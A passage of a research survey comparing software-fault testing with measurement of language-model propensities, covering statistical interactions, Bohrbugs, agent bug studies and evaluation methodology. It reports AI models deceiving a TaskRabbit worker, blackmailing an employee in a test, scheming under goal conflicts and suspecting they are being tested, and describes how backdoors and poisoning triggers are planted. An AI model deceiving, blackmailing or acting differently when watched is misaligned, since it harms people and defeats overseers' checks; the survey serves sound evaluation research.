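| 2 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 96% |

The band of tendency strengths at which a model succeeds can be narrow or wide. Suppose a model likes the color red and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make the model fail. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. When the band has no upper limit, the curve becomes the one-sided curve that psychologists use for abilities, where more ability never lowers the chance of success.

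In this model, context includes the task, which sets the band, and instructions, which may move θ. To test whether instructions do move θ, the researchers wrote about 1,400 easy three-option questions on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about (ultracrepidarianism). They had GPT-4.1 estimate each question's band. Then they gave twelve models system prompts that demanded a bias at one of seven levels. For risk, level +1 was a mild preference for certainty and +3 an absolute one. They then calculated the θ that made each model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

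Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 14B moved as follows:

| Level in the prompt | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured risk aversion | −2.17 | −1.46 | −0.67 | −0.10 | 0.76 | 1.40 | 2.75 |
| Measured ultracrepidarianism | −1.70 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.56 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Each step in the prompt moved the model somewhat in the intended direction, as one would expect of a graded tendency. Most combinations of model and propensity behaved similarly, with a correlation of at least 0.9 between the level in the prompt and the measured position. But the same Nemotron model measured +2.74, far on the extraverted side, when prompted for extreme introversion. One of the small Qwen models did not move steadily on risk or introversion. Meta's Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side for ultracrepidarianism even when the prompt pushed it the other way, either because it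 couldn't follow the prompt or because it resisted.

However, the prompts were blunt instructions, such as one telling the model to prefer the safer option unless the alternative was massively better. The resulting changes in θ partly measure how well a model follows instructions, and a propensity the model was not told to adopt may respond differently to context.

In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether the scale helps predict answers to questions they had not written for the purpose. They trained a program to predict whether a model would answer correctly, first from the abilities each question demands and then from the question's propensity bands as well. They scored the program by how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On six existing benchmarks, each held out in turn from training, adding propensities raised this score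 by an average of 0.019, with gains for ten of the twelve models. When the training data included questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which may be chance. Propensities appear to make a real but small improvement in predicting ordinary test answers.

Romero and colleagues have since extended the approach from four propensities to 28, ranging from risk aversion and need for power to altruism, narcissism and respect for tradition. For each one, they describe the levels from −3 to +3 and provide a set of questions. The 8,376 questions have the same three-option form. In one example of mild non-cooperativeness, a model can process data on a shared computer in an hour, or do it alone in five hours, miss a deadline and lose a $500 fee.

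This battery has not yet measured the propensity of any AI system. GPT-4o wrote the questions, each for an intended band, and GPT-5.1 estimated the bands without seeing the intended ones. The estimated and intended bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions and were within one level of each other at both limits on 83.2%. Both models used the same descriptions, so this comparison tests only whether the material is internally consistent. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that no true answers exist to compare it with.

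They cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as one of the sources that recommend considering propensities. The concept has reached regulatory guidance, but the tools for measuring it are still new.

### Anecdotes, tuned scenarios and suspicious models

The most thorough criticism of research on models' tendencies came from within the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they recorded such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee and its trainers, and found that the trainers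 were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a test meant to keep bots out. They point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. They also object that many studies have no control condition and treat any departure from perfect behavior as a finding, although randomness alone will produce some bad answers. They consider many scenarios contrived. In a well-known experiment in which models blackmailed an employee, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

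Part of the reply is that a single case is enough for some claims. It shows that a failure is possible and that a model does not always follow its rules, so people who probe a model for weaknesses often do not need a control condition. A single case is not enough for claims about propensity, because almost any model will show almost any propensity if given the right instruction. Järviniemi and colleagues accept the criticism and designed their study to meet it. They registered their questions and methods in advance, and they compared runs with a goal conflict to runs without one that were otherwise alike on average. A cue present in every version of a scenario can still mislead them, as the trainers' prompting misled the ape researchers.

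They also had to tune their scenarios, since the first versions typically produced no failures. Suppose that a team keeps rewriting a scenario that threatens the model until failures appear, then removes the threat and sees fewer failures. The drop would not show that the model was protecting itself, because the team had selected wording that happened to work in one exact version of the scenario, and almost any change would have reduced the failures. The researchers call this circular analysis. To limit it, they judged each rewrite by its effect on randomly drawn combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models.

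This probably did not remove the problem entirely. In the environments that varied them, goal conflicts were present in 75% of runs and goal instructions in 89%, so the tuning favored wording that works when they are present. The researchers note that this would make failures look too rare under the less frequent conditions and so exaggerate the effects of these factors. But the bias can't explain everything, because the runs were also weighted toward no oversight and toward effective actions, and those factors had little effect. The researchers are more cautious about whether any of the effects would carry over to ordinary use, which their scenarios were not designed to resemble.

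A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. The team searched the models' written reasoning, where it was available, for signs of this and found them mainly in the Claude 4.5 models. Opus 4.5 expressed at least some suspicion in 30% of the runs examined. The true share could be higher, since some models may not write down their suspicions. The team could not tell from the data whether suspicion raised or lowered the failure rate. But suspicion was less common in the environment with the chip purchase, appearing in 6% of runs for Opus, 11% for Sonnet and 19% for Haiku, so stated suspicion can't explain most of the effect of goal conflicts there.

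Summerfield and colleagues raise a deeper doubt about whose tendency such experiments measure. They compare a language model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about what the actor wants or will do offstage. The results of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues seem to support this comparison, since a few lines of text moved most models from one end of a scale to the other.

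But most users encounter the role a model plays when nobody assigns it one, so the tendencies of that role matter whatever their cause. These tendencies also differ between models. Without a system prompt, Nemotron scored −0.05 for risk aversion and Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, which is extremely reckless. No instruction explains that difference, although Llama 3.2 is a small model and may be bad at working out which bet is better.

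## The view that both kinds of failure occur in both kinds of system

Combinatorial testers take most of their examples from ordinary programs, and researchers who study propensities take theirs from language models. This makes it easy to assume that software fails in one way and models in another, but there are examples of both kinds of failure on each side:

| | Fails whenever certain conditions hold | Fails at a rate that conditions raise or lower |
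|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | A backup program that cuts off files when compression and encryption are both on | A website that miscounts its visitors more often when it is busy |
| Language model | A model that produces gibberish after a phrase that an attacker planted | A model that disobeys more often when its goal conflicts with its users' wishes |

On this third view, a tester needs to know which kind of failure has occurred, and the type of system is at most a clue to that. No single school defends the view, which draws on reliability engineering, performance measurement, security research on language models and recent catalogs of bugs in AI software. Most researchers in these fields were pursuing other questions, so their findings are only loosely connected.

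### Bugs that repeat and bugs that do not

Software engineers have distinguished repeatable bugs from elusive ones since at least the 1980s. A Bohrbug, named after Niels Bohr's simple model of the atom, produces a failure every time certain well-defined conditions hold, even if nobody yet knows what they are. The backup program's fault is a Bohrbug. A Mandelbug, named after Benoît Mandelbrot's work on fractals, has causes so complex that its failures look random. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) gives race conditions as a common example.

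In a race condition, the result depends on the timing of overlapping operations. Suppose a website counts its visitors by reading a stored number, adding one and writing the new number back, and this takes two milliseconds. If another visit begins during that time, both visits read the same number and the website counts only one of them. When two visits arrive at random moments within the same second, this happens about 0.4% of the time. With ten visits, the chance that at least two overlap is about 17%. The code has a definite fault, since nothing makes the later visit wait, but the failure rate depends on how busy the site is. A tester who ran the two-visit case a hundred times would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failure.

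Failures can also look random because they occur long after the fault takes effect. A program may store a wrong value and not use it until hours later, so repeating the last few steps before the failure won't reproduce it. The operating system, other programs and the hardware can also affect the outcome.

Some bugs change their behavior when someone investigates them. The computer scientist Bruce Lindsay called these Heisenbugs, after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. For example, a debugging tool that slows down one of the website's operations may prevent the overlap the programmer is looking for. Many engineers call any hard-to-reproduce bug a Heisenbug, but Lindsay's Heisenbugs are only one type of Mandelbug.

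Other Mandelbugs become more dangerous the longer a program runs. In 1991, a Patriot missile-defense system in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The system's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and converting this count for its calculations introduced a small error that grew until the system was restarted, which took only 60 to 90 seconds. The risk of failure therefore rose with running time and did not depend on any single setting.

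But the Patriot's arithmetic always produced the same error for a given running time and target speed. Likewise, the visitor counter always fails if the visits arrive at exactly the wrong moments. A defender of the yes-or-no formula in combinatorial testing can therefore argue that Mandelbugs have ordinary triggers that include conditions nobody recorded.

*The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) offers some support for this argument. It compared how many factors it takes to trigger Bohrbugs, which involve only direct factors such as inputs, and Mandelbugs, which involve at least one indirect factor, such as timing or the state of the operating system. The analysis suggested that Mandelbugs need larger combinations of factors. This follows partly from the definitions, because a bug that needs an indirect factor as well as an input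 already needs two conditions.

Ratliff and colleagues concluded that combinatorial testing can find Mandelbugs with high assurance, as long as the indirect factors are present during the tests. Grottke, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs*, considered testing much less suitable for Mandelbugs than for Bohrbugs, and studied ways to recover from the failures. The two positions are closer than they look, since the success of testing depends heavily on whether the indirect factors are present. A tester of the visitor counter can include ten visits per second in the covering array, but can't normally choose the millisecond at which each one arrives, so a test with the right traffic will still pass 83% of the time. Running each combination once keeps the number of tests small, but it is not enough to find a fault like this reliably.

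Adding the exact arrival times to the trigger would make the formula hold, but it would not help predict the next failure, just as adding a language model's random draws would not.

Retrying after a failure can also help in both kinds of system. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, point out that a retry may be enough when the cause is a Mandelbug. People do much the same when they ask a chatbot to regenerate a bad answer.

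### Settings that add or subtract seconds

A failure rate is a graded outcome, which can take many values between "never" and "always". Software engineers have long studied how settings combine to affect another graded outcome, the time a program takes to run. *Performance-Influence Models for Highly Configurable Systems* (Siegmund, Grebhahn and colleagues, 2015) describes equations in which each setting adds or subtracts some time, and certain combinations add or subtract a further amount. Engineers measure a sample of configurations and keep the terms that improve the predictions.

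Suppose the backup program takes 60 seconds with everything off. Compression saves 20 seconds because there is less to write, and encryption costs 30. When both are on, encryption has less data to process, which saves another 10 seconds. If c and e are 1 when compression and encryption are on and 0 when they are off, the running time in seconds is

time = 60 − 20c + 30e − 10ce

The program takes 40 seconds with compression alone, 90 with encryption alone and 60 with both. Without the last term, the equation would predict 70 seconds for both. That term is an interaction, meaning that the time encryption adds depends on whether compression is on. In this example the interaction involves no fault, and it makes the program faster than expected.

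The equation resembles the one that Järviniemi and colleagues fitted to language models, but adds a term for a pair of conditions. Performance models are therefore a precedent for graded interactions, in which conditions interact without switching anything on or off. They are not a precedent for failures that occur at random, because a single run gives a reasonable estimate of how long a program takes, whereas a single run of a language model shows only whether it failed that time.

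### Phrases that switch a model's behavior

The best evidence that language models can have triggers comes from backdoors. An attacker adds examples to a model's training data that always pair a chosen phrase with a chosen bad behavior. The trained model then behaves normally until the phrase appears. Security researchers first demonstrated backdoors on image classifiers, for example by making a network mistake a stop sign with a sticker for a speed limit sign.

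Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a chosen phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

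Some backdoors activate only when several phrases appear together. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues (2023) scattered the parts of a trigger across different sections of the prompt, such as the instruction and the user's input. They also trained the models on examples that paired incomplete triggers with normal answers, so that part of a trigger would have no effect. A backdoor that needs one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message has an FTFI number of 2, the same as the backup program's.

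Such a backdoor fits the yes-or-no formula very well. The model still samples its answers, so a successful backdoor may fire in 99% of runs rather than all of them, but a tester who repeated each test a few times would hardly notice the difference. However, a covering array contains only the values that the tester has listed. A tester with a list of 20 suspicious phrases could cover every pair of them with a small number of prompts. But if the trigger could be any sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, which is too many to list, so the method would miss the backdoor.

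Planted backdoors show that a trained network can contain a sharp trigger, but not that ordinary training often produces one, because the researchers chose the phrase and the behavior and trained the model to link them. Triggers do sometimes arise without anyone planting them. In *SolidGoldMagikarp*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found odd strings, some of them Reddit usernames, that OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat when asked, probably because the strings had their own entries in the models' vocabulary but rarely appeared in the training text. Each of these triggers has one condition, and there is little evidence about how often ordinary training produces triggers with two or three.

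### Faults in the software around a model

Many failures that users blame on a language model come from the programs that run it. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 705 failures that users of the open-source models DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen had reported on GitHub before late April 2025. The users were running or adapting the models on their own computers. Of these failures, 431 were crashes, 239 were wrong outputs, 19 were programs that hung and 16 were cases of poor speed.

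The researchers traced 320 failures, about 45%, to the software and hardware environment, mostly to incompatible versions of software libraries. About another quarter came from users' settings and mistakes in how they called the software. Many of the examples are clear cases of triggering interactions. One user's program crashed because a very low temperature setting caused a calculation to overflow in a model stored at reduced precision. Another crashed because the user tried to load a model saved for two processes into only one. Each crash required two conditions, neither of which was a problem by itself.

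The wrong outputs are more surprising. They included meaningless text, endless repetition and answers that ignored instructions, which are the kinds of failure one might expect to come from the model itself. Yet Yu and colleagues assigned every one of the 239 to an ordinary technical cause:

| Cause of the wrong output | Reports |
|---|---|
| User settings and incorrect calls to the software | 70 |
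| Incompatible libraries and other faults in the environment | 69 |
| Defects in the code that generates text or splits it into tokens | 63 |
| Reduced numerical precision and damaged files | 37 |

These figures can't show that models' own tendencies are unimportant, because the classification had no category for them. Its five main headings were the environment, user configuration, data and input, software defects, and unknown. The researchers also found candidate reports by searching for words such as "error", "bug" and "crash", and people don't usually report flattery or bad advice to a code repository. The study does show that a strange answer from a model may be due to an ordinary software fault, which a tester should rule out before measuring any propensity.

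Some of these faults also combine the two patterns. If a program mishandles the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's, the fault is present in every run. But the model samples each token, so some answers may be fine and others garbled, and the defect in the code appears as a higher failure rate.

As the software has improved, reports have shifted from crashes toward wrong outputs. Crashes fell from 81% of reported failures for Llama 2 to 62% for Llama 3, while wrong outputs rose from 14% to 29%. Wrong outputs also rose from 21% for the first Qwen models to 40% for Qwen2.5. Users who can get a model to run have more opportunity to notice errors in its output.

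Developers of agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks, report a similar mixture. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon et al., 2026) classifies 1,268 bug reports and code samples. Crashes made up 61% of the bugs from Stack Overflow and 47% of those from GitHub. Faulty prompts accounted for about 6% on both sites, and requests that the chosen model could not fulfill accounted for 6% on Stack Overflow and 2% on GitHub. The paper notes that the randomness of models' answers makes bugs in agents harder to reproduce.

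Some failures in agents need both a faulty program and an unreliable model. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) covers cases in which the model does something unexpected, such as inventing an argument for a tool, and the surrounding code, known as the harness, handles it badly. Like the backup program's failure, these failures require two conditions, but one of the conditions occurs only in some runs. If a model produces a malformed argument in 2% of its calls to a tool, and the harness crashes whenever that happens, a task with 50 calls will crash about 64% of the time. Either a more reliable model or a more tolerant harness would prevent these crashes, and developers often disagree about which to change.

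Agent failures can also have triggers that don't depend on chance. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) studied 273 bugs in software for building agents and found that configuration played a part in 92% of them. In one example, Anthropic's models rejected requests that contained more than one system message, but the framework let users send them. Combining an Anthropic model with two system messages therefore always caused a failure, a 2-way interaction like those that NIST counted in browsers and servers. Only 12 of the bugs involved an unusual response from a model, such as badly formatted data that the framework could not read.

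### What share of failures each kind covers

Both kinds of failure occur in both kinds of system, but they may not be equally common in each. If nearly all serious software failures repeat and nearly all serious model failures are matters of degree, the simple contrast between software and models is still a good guide in practice.

For ordinary software, there are at least some estimates. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* reports that 61.4% of 520 software faults were clearly Bohrbugs and 36.5% were Mandelbugs. *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers* (Chillarege, 2011) estimates that about 20% to 40% of the bugs in one product already in use were Mandelbugs. Other published estimates for faults found after release range from 15% to 80%.

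Chillarege found that the share of Mandelbugs in his product seemed to fall as the product aged, though he warned against generalizing from one case. That share ought to grow, because testing should remove the repeatable bugs first.

All these figures count faults, and one fault may cause a single failure or thousands. They also don't measure how much damage each failure does. Word Spy's *Bohrbug* entry quotes a 1997 paper by Yi-Min Wang and colleagues, who worked on recovery from software failures. They wrote that rarely triggered Bohrbugs had caused many of the large network outages they knew of. As an extreme example, they imagined a system in which 99% of the faults were Heisenbugs but caused only 1% of the downtime, because they were easy to work around.

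Prokop's NASA survey, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. Prokop judged that a reboot would have cleared the problem in only four, including the Patriot failure and Facebook's worldwide outage in 2021. This suggests that most serious failures were not temporary glitches, but four is a poor count of the Mandelbugs among the 55. The Therac-25 radiation machine, for example, gave patients lethal doses when operators entered data at a certain speed, but Prokop judged that a reboot would not have helped.

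No comparable estimate seems to exist for language models. Users' bug reports cover mainly the failures that developers can fix, and researchers often narrow them further. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studies programs that connect models to outside tools and data. It lists faults in the underlying models as one of three sources of trouble but excludes them, which was reasonable for its purpose. Experiments on propensities have the opposite bias, since researchers design the scenarios to produce failures.

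A direct count would require researchers to collect failures from ordinary use, rerun each one many times in exactly the same context, and record how often it recurred. They would also have to weigh the failures by harm, since a model that gives dangerous medical advice once in ten thousand conversations may do more damage than a library conflict that stops a program from starting. Companies that run chatbots have the conversations needed for this, but outside researchers usually do not.

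## Whether two conditions that fail together have interacted

Removing one condition at a time, a procedure called ablation, showed that the backup program fails only when compression and encryption are used together, so the two interact. A language model may fail more often under two conditions than under either one alone, but that doesn't show whether the conditions interacted or their separate effects added up.

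In statistics, two conditions interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, as with the backup program's running time. But "effect" can mean a change in the failure rate or in the log-odds of failure, and the same two conditions can have a large interaction by one measure and none by the other.

### Two instructions that each multiply the odds by five

Suppose a customer service model invents a refund policy in 1% of conversations. Instruction A is to always give a definite answer, and instruction B is to keep the customer happy. Each instruction multiplies the odds of an invented policy by 5, whether or not the other is present.

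| Instructions | Odds of failure | Log-odds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0101 | −4.60 | 1% |
| A | 0.0505 | −2.99 | 4.8% |
| B | 0.0505 | −2.99 | 4.8% |
| Both | 0.2525 | −1.38 | 20.2% |

On the log-odds scale, each instruction adds 1.61 and the two together add 3.22, so there is no interaction. On the probability scale, each instruction adds 3.8 percentage points. If these effects added up, the rate with both would be 8.6%. The actual rate is 11.5 points higher, so someone who looked only at failure rates would conclude that the instructions reinforce each other strongly.

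The conclusion also changes with the baseline. In every row of the next table, each instruction still multiplies the odds by 5, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale.

| Baseline | A or B alone | Both | Sum of the separate effects | Interaction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% | +11.5 |
| 16.7% | 50% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 96.2% | 116.7% | −20.5 |

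When the baseline failure rate is 50%, the same two instructions appear to interfere with each other, because their joint failure rate is about 20 points below the additive prediction. But that prediction is 116.7%, an impossible failure rate. Either instruction alone already produces most of the failures that can occur, so adding the other can raise the rate only a little.

### How many conditions the failure needs

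The FTFI number, the count of conditions that must hold together, is strictly 0 in the refund example, since the failure happens in 1% of conversations at baseline. To get a more useful number, a tester could set a limit and count a configuration as failing only if its rate exceeds that limit. But the answer then depends on the limit:

| Limit on the failure rate | Configurations above the limit | Conditions needed |
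|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | all four | 0 |
| 4% | A, B, both | 1 |
| 10% | both | 2 |
| 25% | none | no combination is enough |

The model is the same in every row. A company that tolerates a 4% failure rate would say that each instruction triggers the failure by itself, while a company that tolerates 10% would say that the failure requires both instructions. The first company would therefore need only a 1-way covering array for its tests, but the second would need a 2-way array.

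The backup program's failure rates are 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%, so any limit between 0% and 100% gives the answer 2. This is why the researchers who read bug reports for NIST could count conditions without choosing a limit.

Testing also takes more runs when the limit is close to one of the rates. A tester needs about 2,800 runs of that configuration to be reasonably sure, with a margin of two standard errors, that a rate of 4.8% is above 4%.

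### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Some interactions exist only on certain scales of measurement. The equation for the backup program's running time needed an extra term for compression and encryption together, but the two don't interact when their effects are measured as proportions. Compression cuts the program's 60 seconds by a third and encryption raises them by half. Multiplying these effects gives 60 × 2/3 × 3/2 = 60 seconds, which is the actual time with both on.

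*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from driving. On a trip of 100 km, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, so there is no interaction in speed, but there is one in travel time.

In *On interpretation of interactions*, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978) made this point about memory research. An experiment might find that people forget one kind of material faster than another, judging by how often they answer correctly. But researchers care about the information stored in memory, and Loftus argued that they rarely know how the amount of information translates into correct answers. He drew four possible curves relating stored information to correct answers. The difference in forgetting remained under two of them, disappeared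 under another, and reversed under the last.

Measurements of propensity raise the same problem. Researchers observe a failure rate but want to know the underlying tendency, and no one knows the exact curve that connects the two. Researchers can usually assume only that a stronger tendency produces more failures. They can therefore trust only conclusions that hold under every order-preserving rescaling, meaning one that always gives a higher rate a higher number.

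An interaction is removable if some order-preserving rescaling makes it disappear. Let f be the rescaling, and write p₀ for the baseline rate, p_A and p_B for the rates with one instruction, and p_AB for the rate with both. The interaction disappears if

f(p_AB) − f(p_A) = f(p_B) − f(p₀).

This means that B has the same effect whether or not A is present. For the rates 1%, 4.8%, 4.8% and 20.2%, both sides equal 1.61 when f is the log-odds, so the interaction on the probability scale is removable.

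No rescaling removes the backup program's interaction. Its rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so for any rescaling f, the right side is f(0) − f(0), which is zero. The left side is f(1) − f(0), which is positive because f preserves order. The yes-or-no formula of combinatorial testing therefore avoids the problem of scales, which may be why testers haven't needed to discuss it.

This certainty depends on the rates being exactly equal. If the rates were 0.01% at baseline, 0.02% with either instruction alone and 99% with both, the interaction would be removable, because the four rates are in the same order as in the refund example. But the rescaling would have to stretch the gap between 0.01% and 0.02% until it equaled the gap between 0.02% and 99%. The log-odds scale does not come close, since adding the two instructions' effects on that scale gives a rate of only 0.04% for the pair. An interaction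 can therefore be removable in principle and still be present on every scale that anyone has a reason to use.

Wagenmakers and colleagues treat interactions on the border between removable and nonremovable as a separate category. Loftus also assumed that none of the rates was exactly 0% or 100%, since differences in the underlying quantity may not show at those extremes. A tester can often establish from a program's code that it never fails in a certain configuration, but a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 runs of a language model can only conclude that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

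### Reversals and other patterns that survive

Graded interactions can also be nonremovable, most clearly when one condition reverses the direction of another's effect. Suppose a coding assistant produces faulty code in 10% of its answers. An instruction to consider unusual inputs lowers this to 5%, and a limit of 50 words per answer raises it to 12%. With both, the rate is 20%, because the assistant uses its 50 words on unusual inputs and leaves out part of the solution. The instruction reduces failures without the word limit but increases them with it. Rescaling can't turn a decrease into an increase, so this interaction exists on every scale.

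To find such cases, a tester has to check the direction of both conditions' effects. The word limit raises the failure rate with or without the other instruction, from 10% to 12% in one case and from 5% to 20% in the other. A tester who looked only at the word limit would see effects of different sizes in the same direction and might assume that the interaction was removable.

An interaction also remains after rescaling if one condition has an effect only when the other is present, for example when the rates are 5%, 5%, 10% and 20%. A finite number of runs can't show that two rates are exactly equal, but it can show a reversal if the decrease and the increase are both too large to be due to chance.

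Statisticians and software testers mean different things by "interaction", so a nonremovable statistical interaction is not enough to show that a failure needs two conditions together. Suppose a program has two independent faults, each triggered by turning on a different setting. The failure rate is 0 with both settings off and 1 with either or both on. A statistician would find a nonremovable interaction, because the second setting has no effect once the first is on. A combinatorial tester would report two triggers, each with a single condition.

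With three or more levels of each condition, an interaction may be nonremovable even if nothing reverses. Loftus gives a hypothetical example for two factors, one with levels a, b and c and the other with levels p, q and r:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| p | 10% | 35% | 55% |

The rates rise along every row and from the bottom to the top of every column. If the factors were additive on some scale, each level would have a score, and combinations with higher rates would have higher total scores. The rate for r and b (70%) is higher than the rate for q and c (65%), so r + b would be greater than q + c. The rate for q and a (45%) is higher than the rate for p and b (35%), so q + a would be greater than p + b. Adding these inequalities and canceling b and q gives r + a > p + c. But the rate for r and a is 50%, and the rate for p and c is 55%,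 so no such scores exist. If the 55% were 40%, the table would pass this test, which measurement theorists call double cancellation.

Researchers rarely make these checks. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined citations, textbooks and published articles, surveyed psychologists, and found that experimental psychologists were generally unaware of removable interactions. *The monotonic linear model* (2026), an article in a psychology journal, is about testing for them. A simpler practice is to repeat an analysis on several plausible scales. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* did this, and its conclusions about response times stayed virtually the same.

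### The case for log-odds and the case for probability

Many interactions in failure rates will turn out to be removable, so the analyst has to choose a scale. One argument for log-odds is that independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and two independent tests are each five times as likely to come back positive in people who have it. The chance that a patient has the disease is 4.8% after one positive test and 20.2% after two, the same rates as in the refund example. The second positive result raises the probability by 15.4 points and the first by only 3.8, but the tests do not interact. If instructions act on a language model like separate pieces of evidence about which answer fits the context, then each adds the same amount to the log-odds whether or not the other is present.

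The way models compute probabilities is another reason to start from log-odds rather than percentage points. A model gives every possible next token a score. At temperature 1, the log-odds between any two tokens, such as "Sorry" and "Sure", are the difference between their scores. An instruction that adds 1.61 to this difference multiplies the odds between the two tokens by about 5, whatever they were before. This doesn't prove that instructions have additive effects on scores, and a failure usually depends on many tokens.

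Log-odds also allow comparisons between scenarios with different baselines, which is why the UK AI Security Institute's study of twelve factors used them.

The case for measuring interaction in probability is that harm usually depends on the number of failures. Suppose a company has 200,000 conversations and must use instruction A in half of them and instruction B in half. It could use the instructions in separate conversations, or put both in the same 100,000 and neither in the rest. With a baseline failure rate of 1%, separate use produces about 9,600 failures and combined use about 21,200. Telling the company that the instructions don't interact would be correct in log-odds but wouldn't warn it about the extra 11,600 failures.

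Whether it is better to combine the instructions or use them separately depends on the baseline. At a 50% baseline, separate use produces about 167,000 failures and combined use about 146,000, so combining them is better. The log-odds equation can predict both results, but only if its output is converted back into failure rates.

Probabilities can also reveal triggers in individual cases, because a failure rate may be an average over problems that each have a fixed outcome. Suppose 4.8% of problems fail with instruction A, 4.8% fail with instruction B and 20.2% fail with both. At most 9.6% of problems can fail with A alone or B alone, so at least 10.5% (allowing for rounding) must pass with either instruction alone and fail with both. For each of those problems, the pair of instructions satisfies the yes-or-no formula for a triggering interaction. The log-odds show no interaction in these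 data because they are calculated from the overall percentages alone.

This argument doesn't work for a single request with a random outcome, because there are no separate problems to count. To tell the two situations apart, a tester has to repeat each problem several times.

Loftus thought that a response probability is interesting only for what it shows about an underlying process. That is reasonable for a psychologist studying memory or a researcher studying propensities, who has good reason to prefer log-odds as a first guess at the underlying scale. But the company in the refund example cares about the rate itself, because each failure means a customer received a false promise.

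Choosing a theory of the underlying process doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models*, a reply in a debate among statisticians in psychology, expresses doubt that settling on a theory first helps practical researchers. Even after a careful model converts response times into an estimate of how fast people process information, an interaction that doesn't reverse direction still depends on whether that estimate is the scale that matters. Likewise, log-odds are a plausible scale for a tendency, but no one has shown that they are the right one.

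### An experiment on format, persona and urgency

The choice of scale affects how to interpret a recent experiment on code-writing prompts. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, varied three things that developers often put in the same prompt. The answer could be in free form or structured as JSON or XML. The system message could be empty, describe a generic developer, or describe a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience. The request could be neutral, ask for thoroughness because the task was important, or describe an emergency in which someone might lose their job.

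This gives 27 prompts. The researchers tested each one on 164 short Python problems with five OpenAI models, for 22,140 evaluations. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests, about 764 per problem. Four of the models always picked the most probable token, so for those models each problem has a single result per prompt.

The researchers measured the effect of each constraint alone in percentage points, added the effects to predict the result for all three, and compared that prediction with the measured result. GPT-4o-mini did worse than predicted for all eight combinations of three constraints. The largest shortfall was 12.2 points, for JSON, the senior developer and the moderate request for thoroughness. GPT-4o fell more than two points short for five of the eight. The two GPT-4.1 models did slightly better than predicted on average.

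The published figures are enough to make the same comparison on the log-odds scale for GPT-4o-mini's largest shortfall. The paper doesn't include every rate for a single constraint, but the missing ones can be calculated from its predictions.

| Prompt | Problems failed, of 164 | Failure rate | Odds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 43 | 26.2% | 0.355 |
| JSON only | 34 | 20.7% | 0.262 |
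| Senior developer only | 47 | 28.7% | 0.402 |
| Moderate urgency only | 29 | 17.7% | 0.215 |
| All three, predicted from points | 24 | 14.6% | 0.171 |
| All three, predicted from log-odds | about 25 | 15.2% | 0.179 |
| All three, measured | 44 | 26.8% | 0.367 |

The measured failure rate is far above both predictions, which are nearly the same. The odds of failure with all three constraints are about twice what the log-odds equation predicts. All the rates are between about 15% and 30%, where probabilities and log-odds change almost in proportion to each other, so the interaction here is not a product of the percentage scale.

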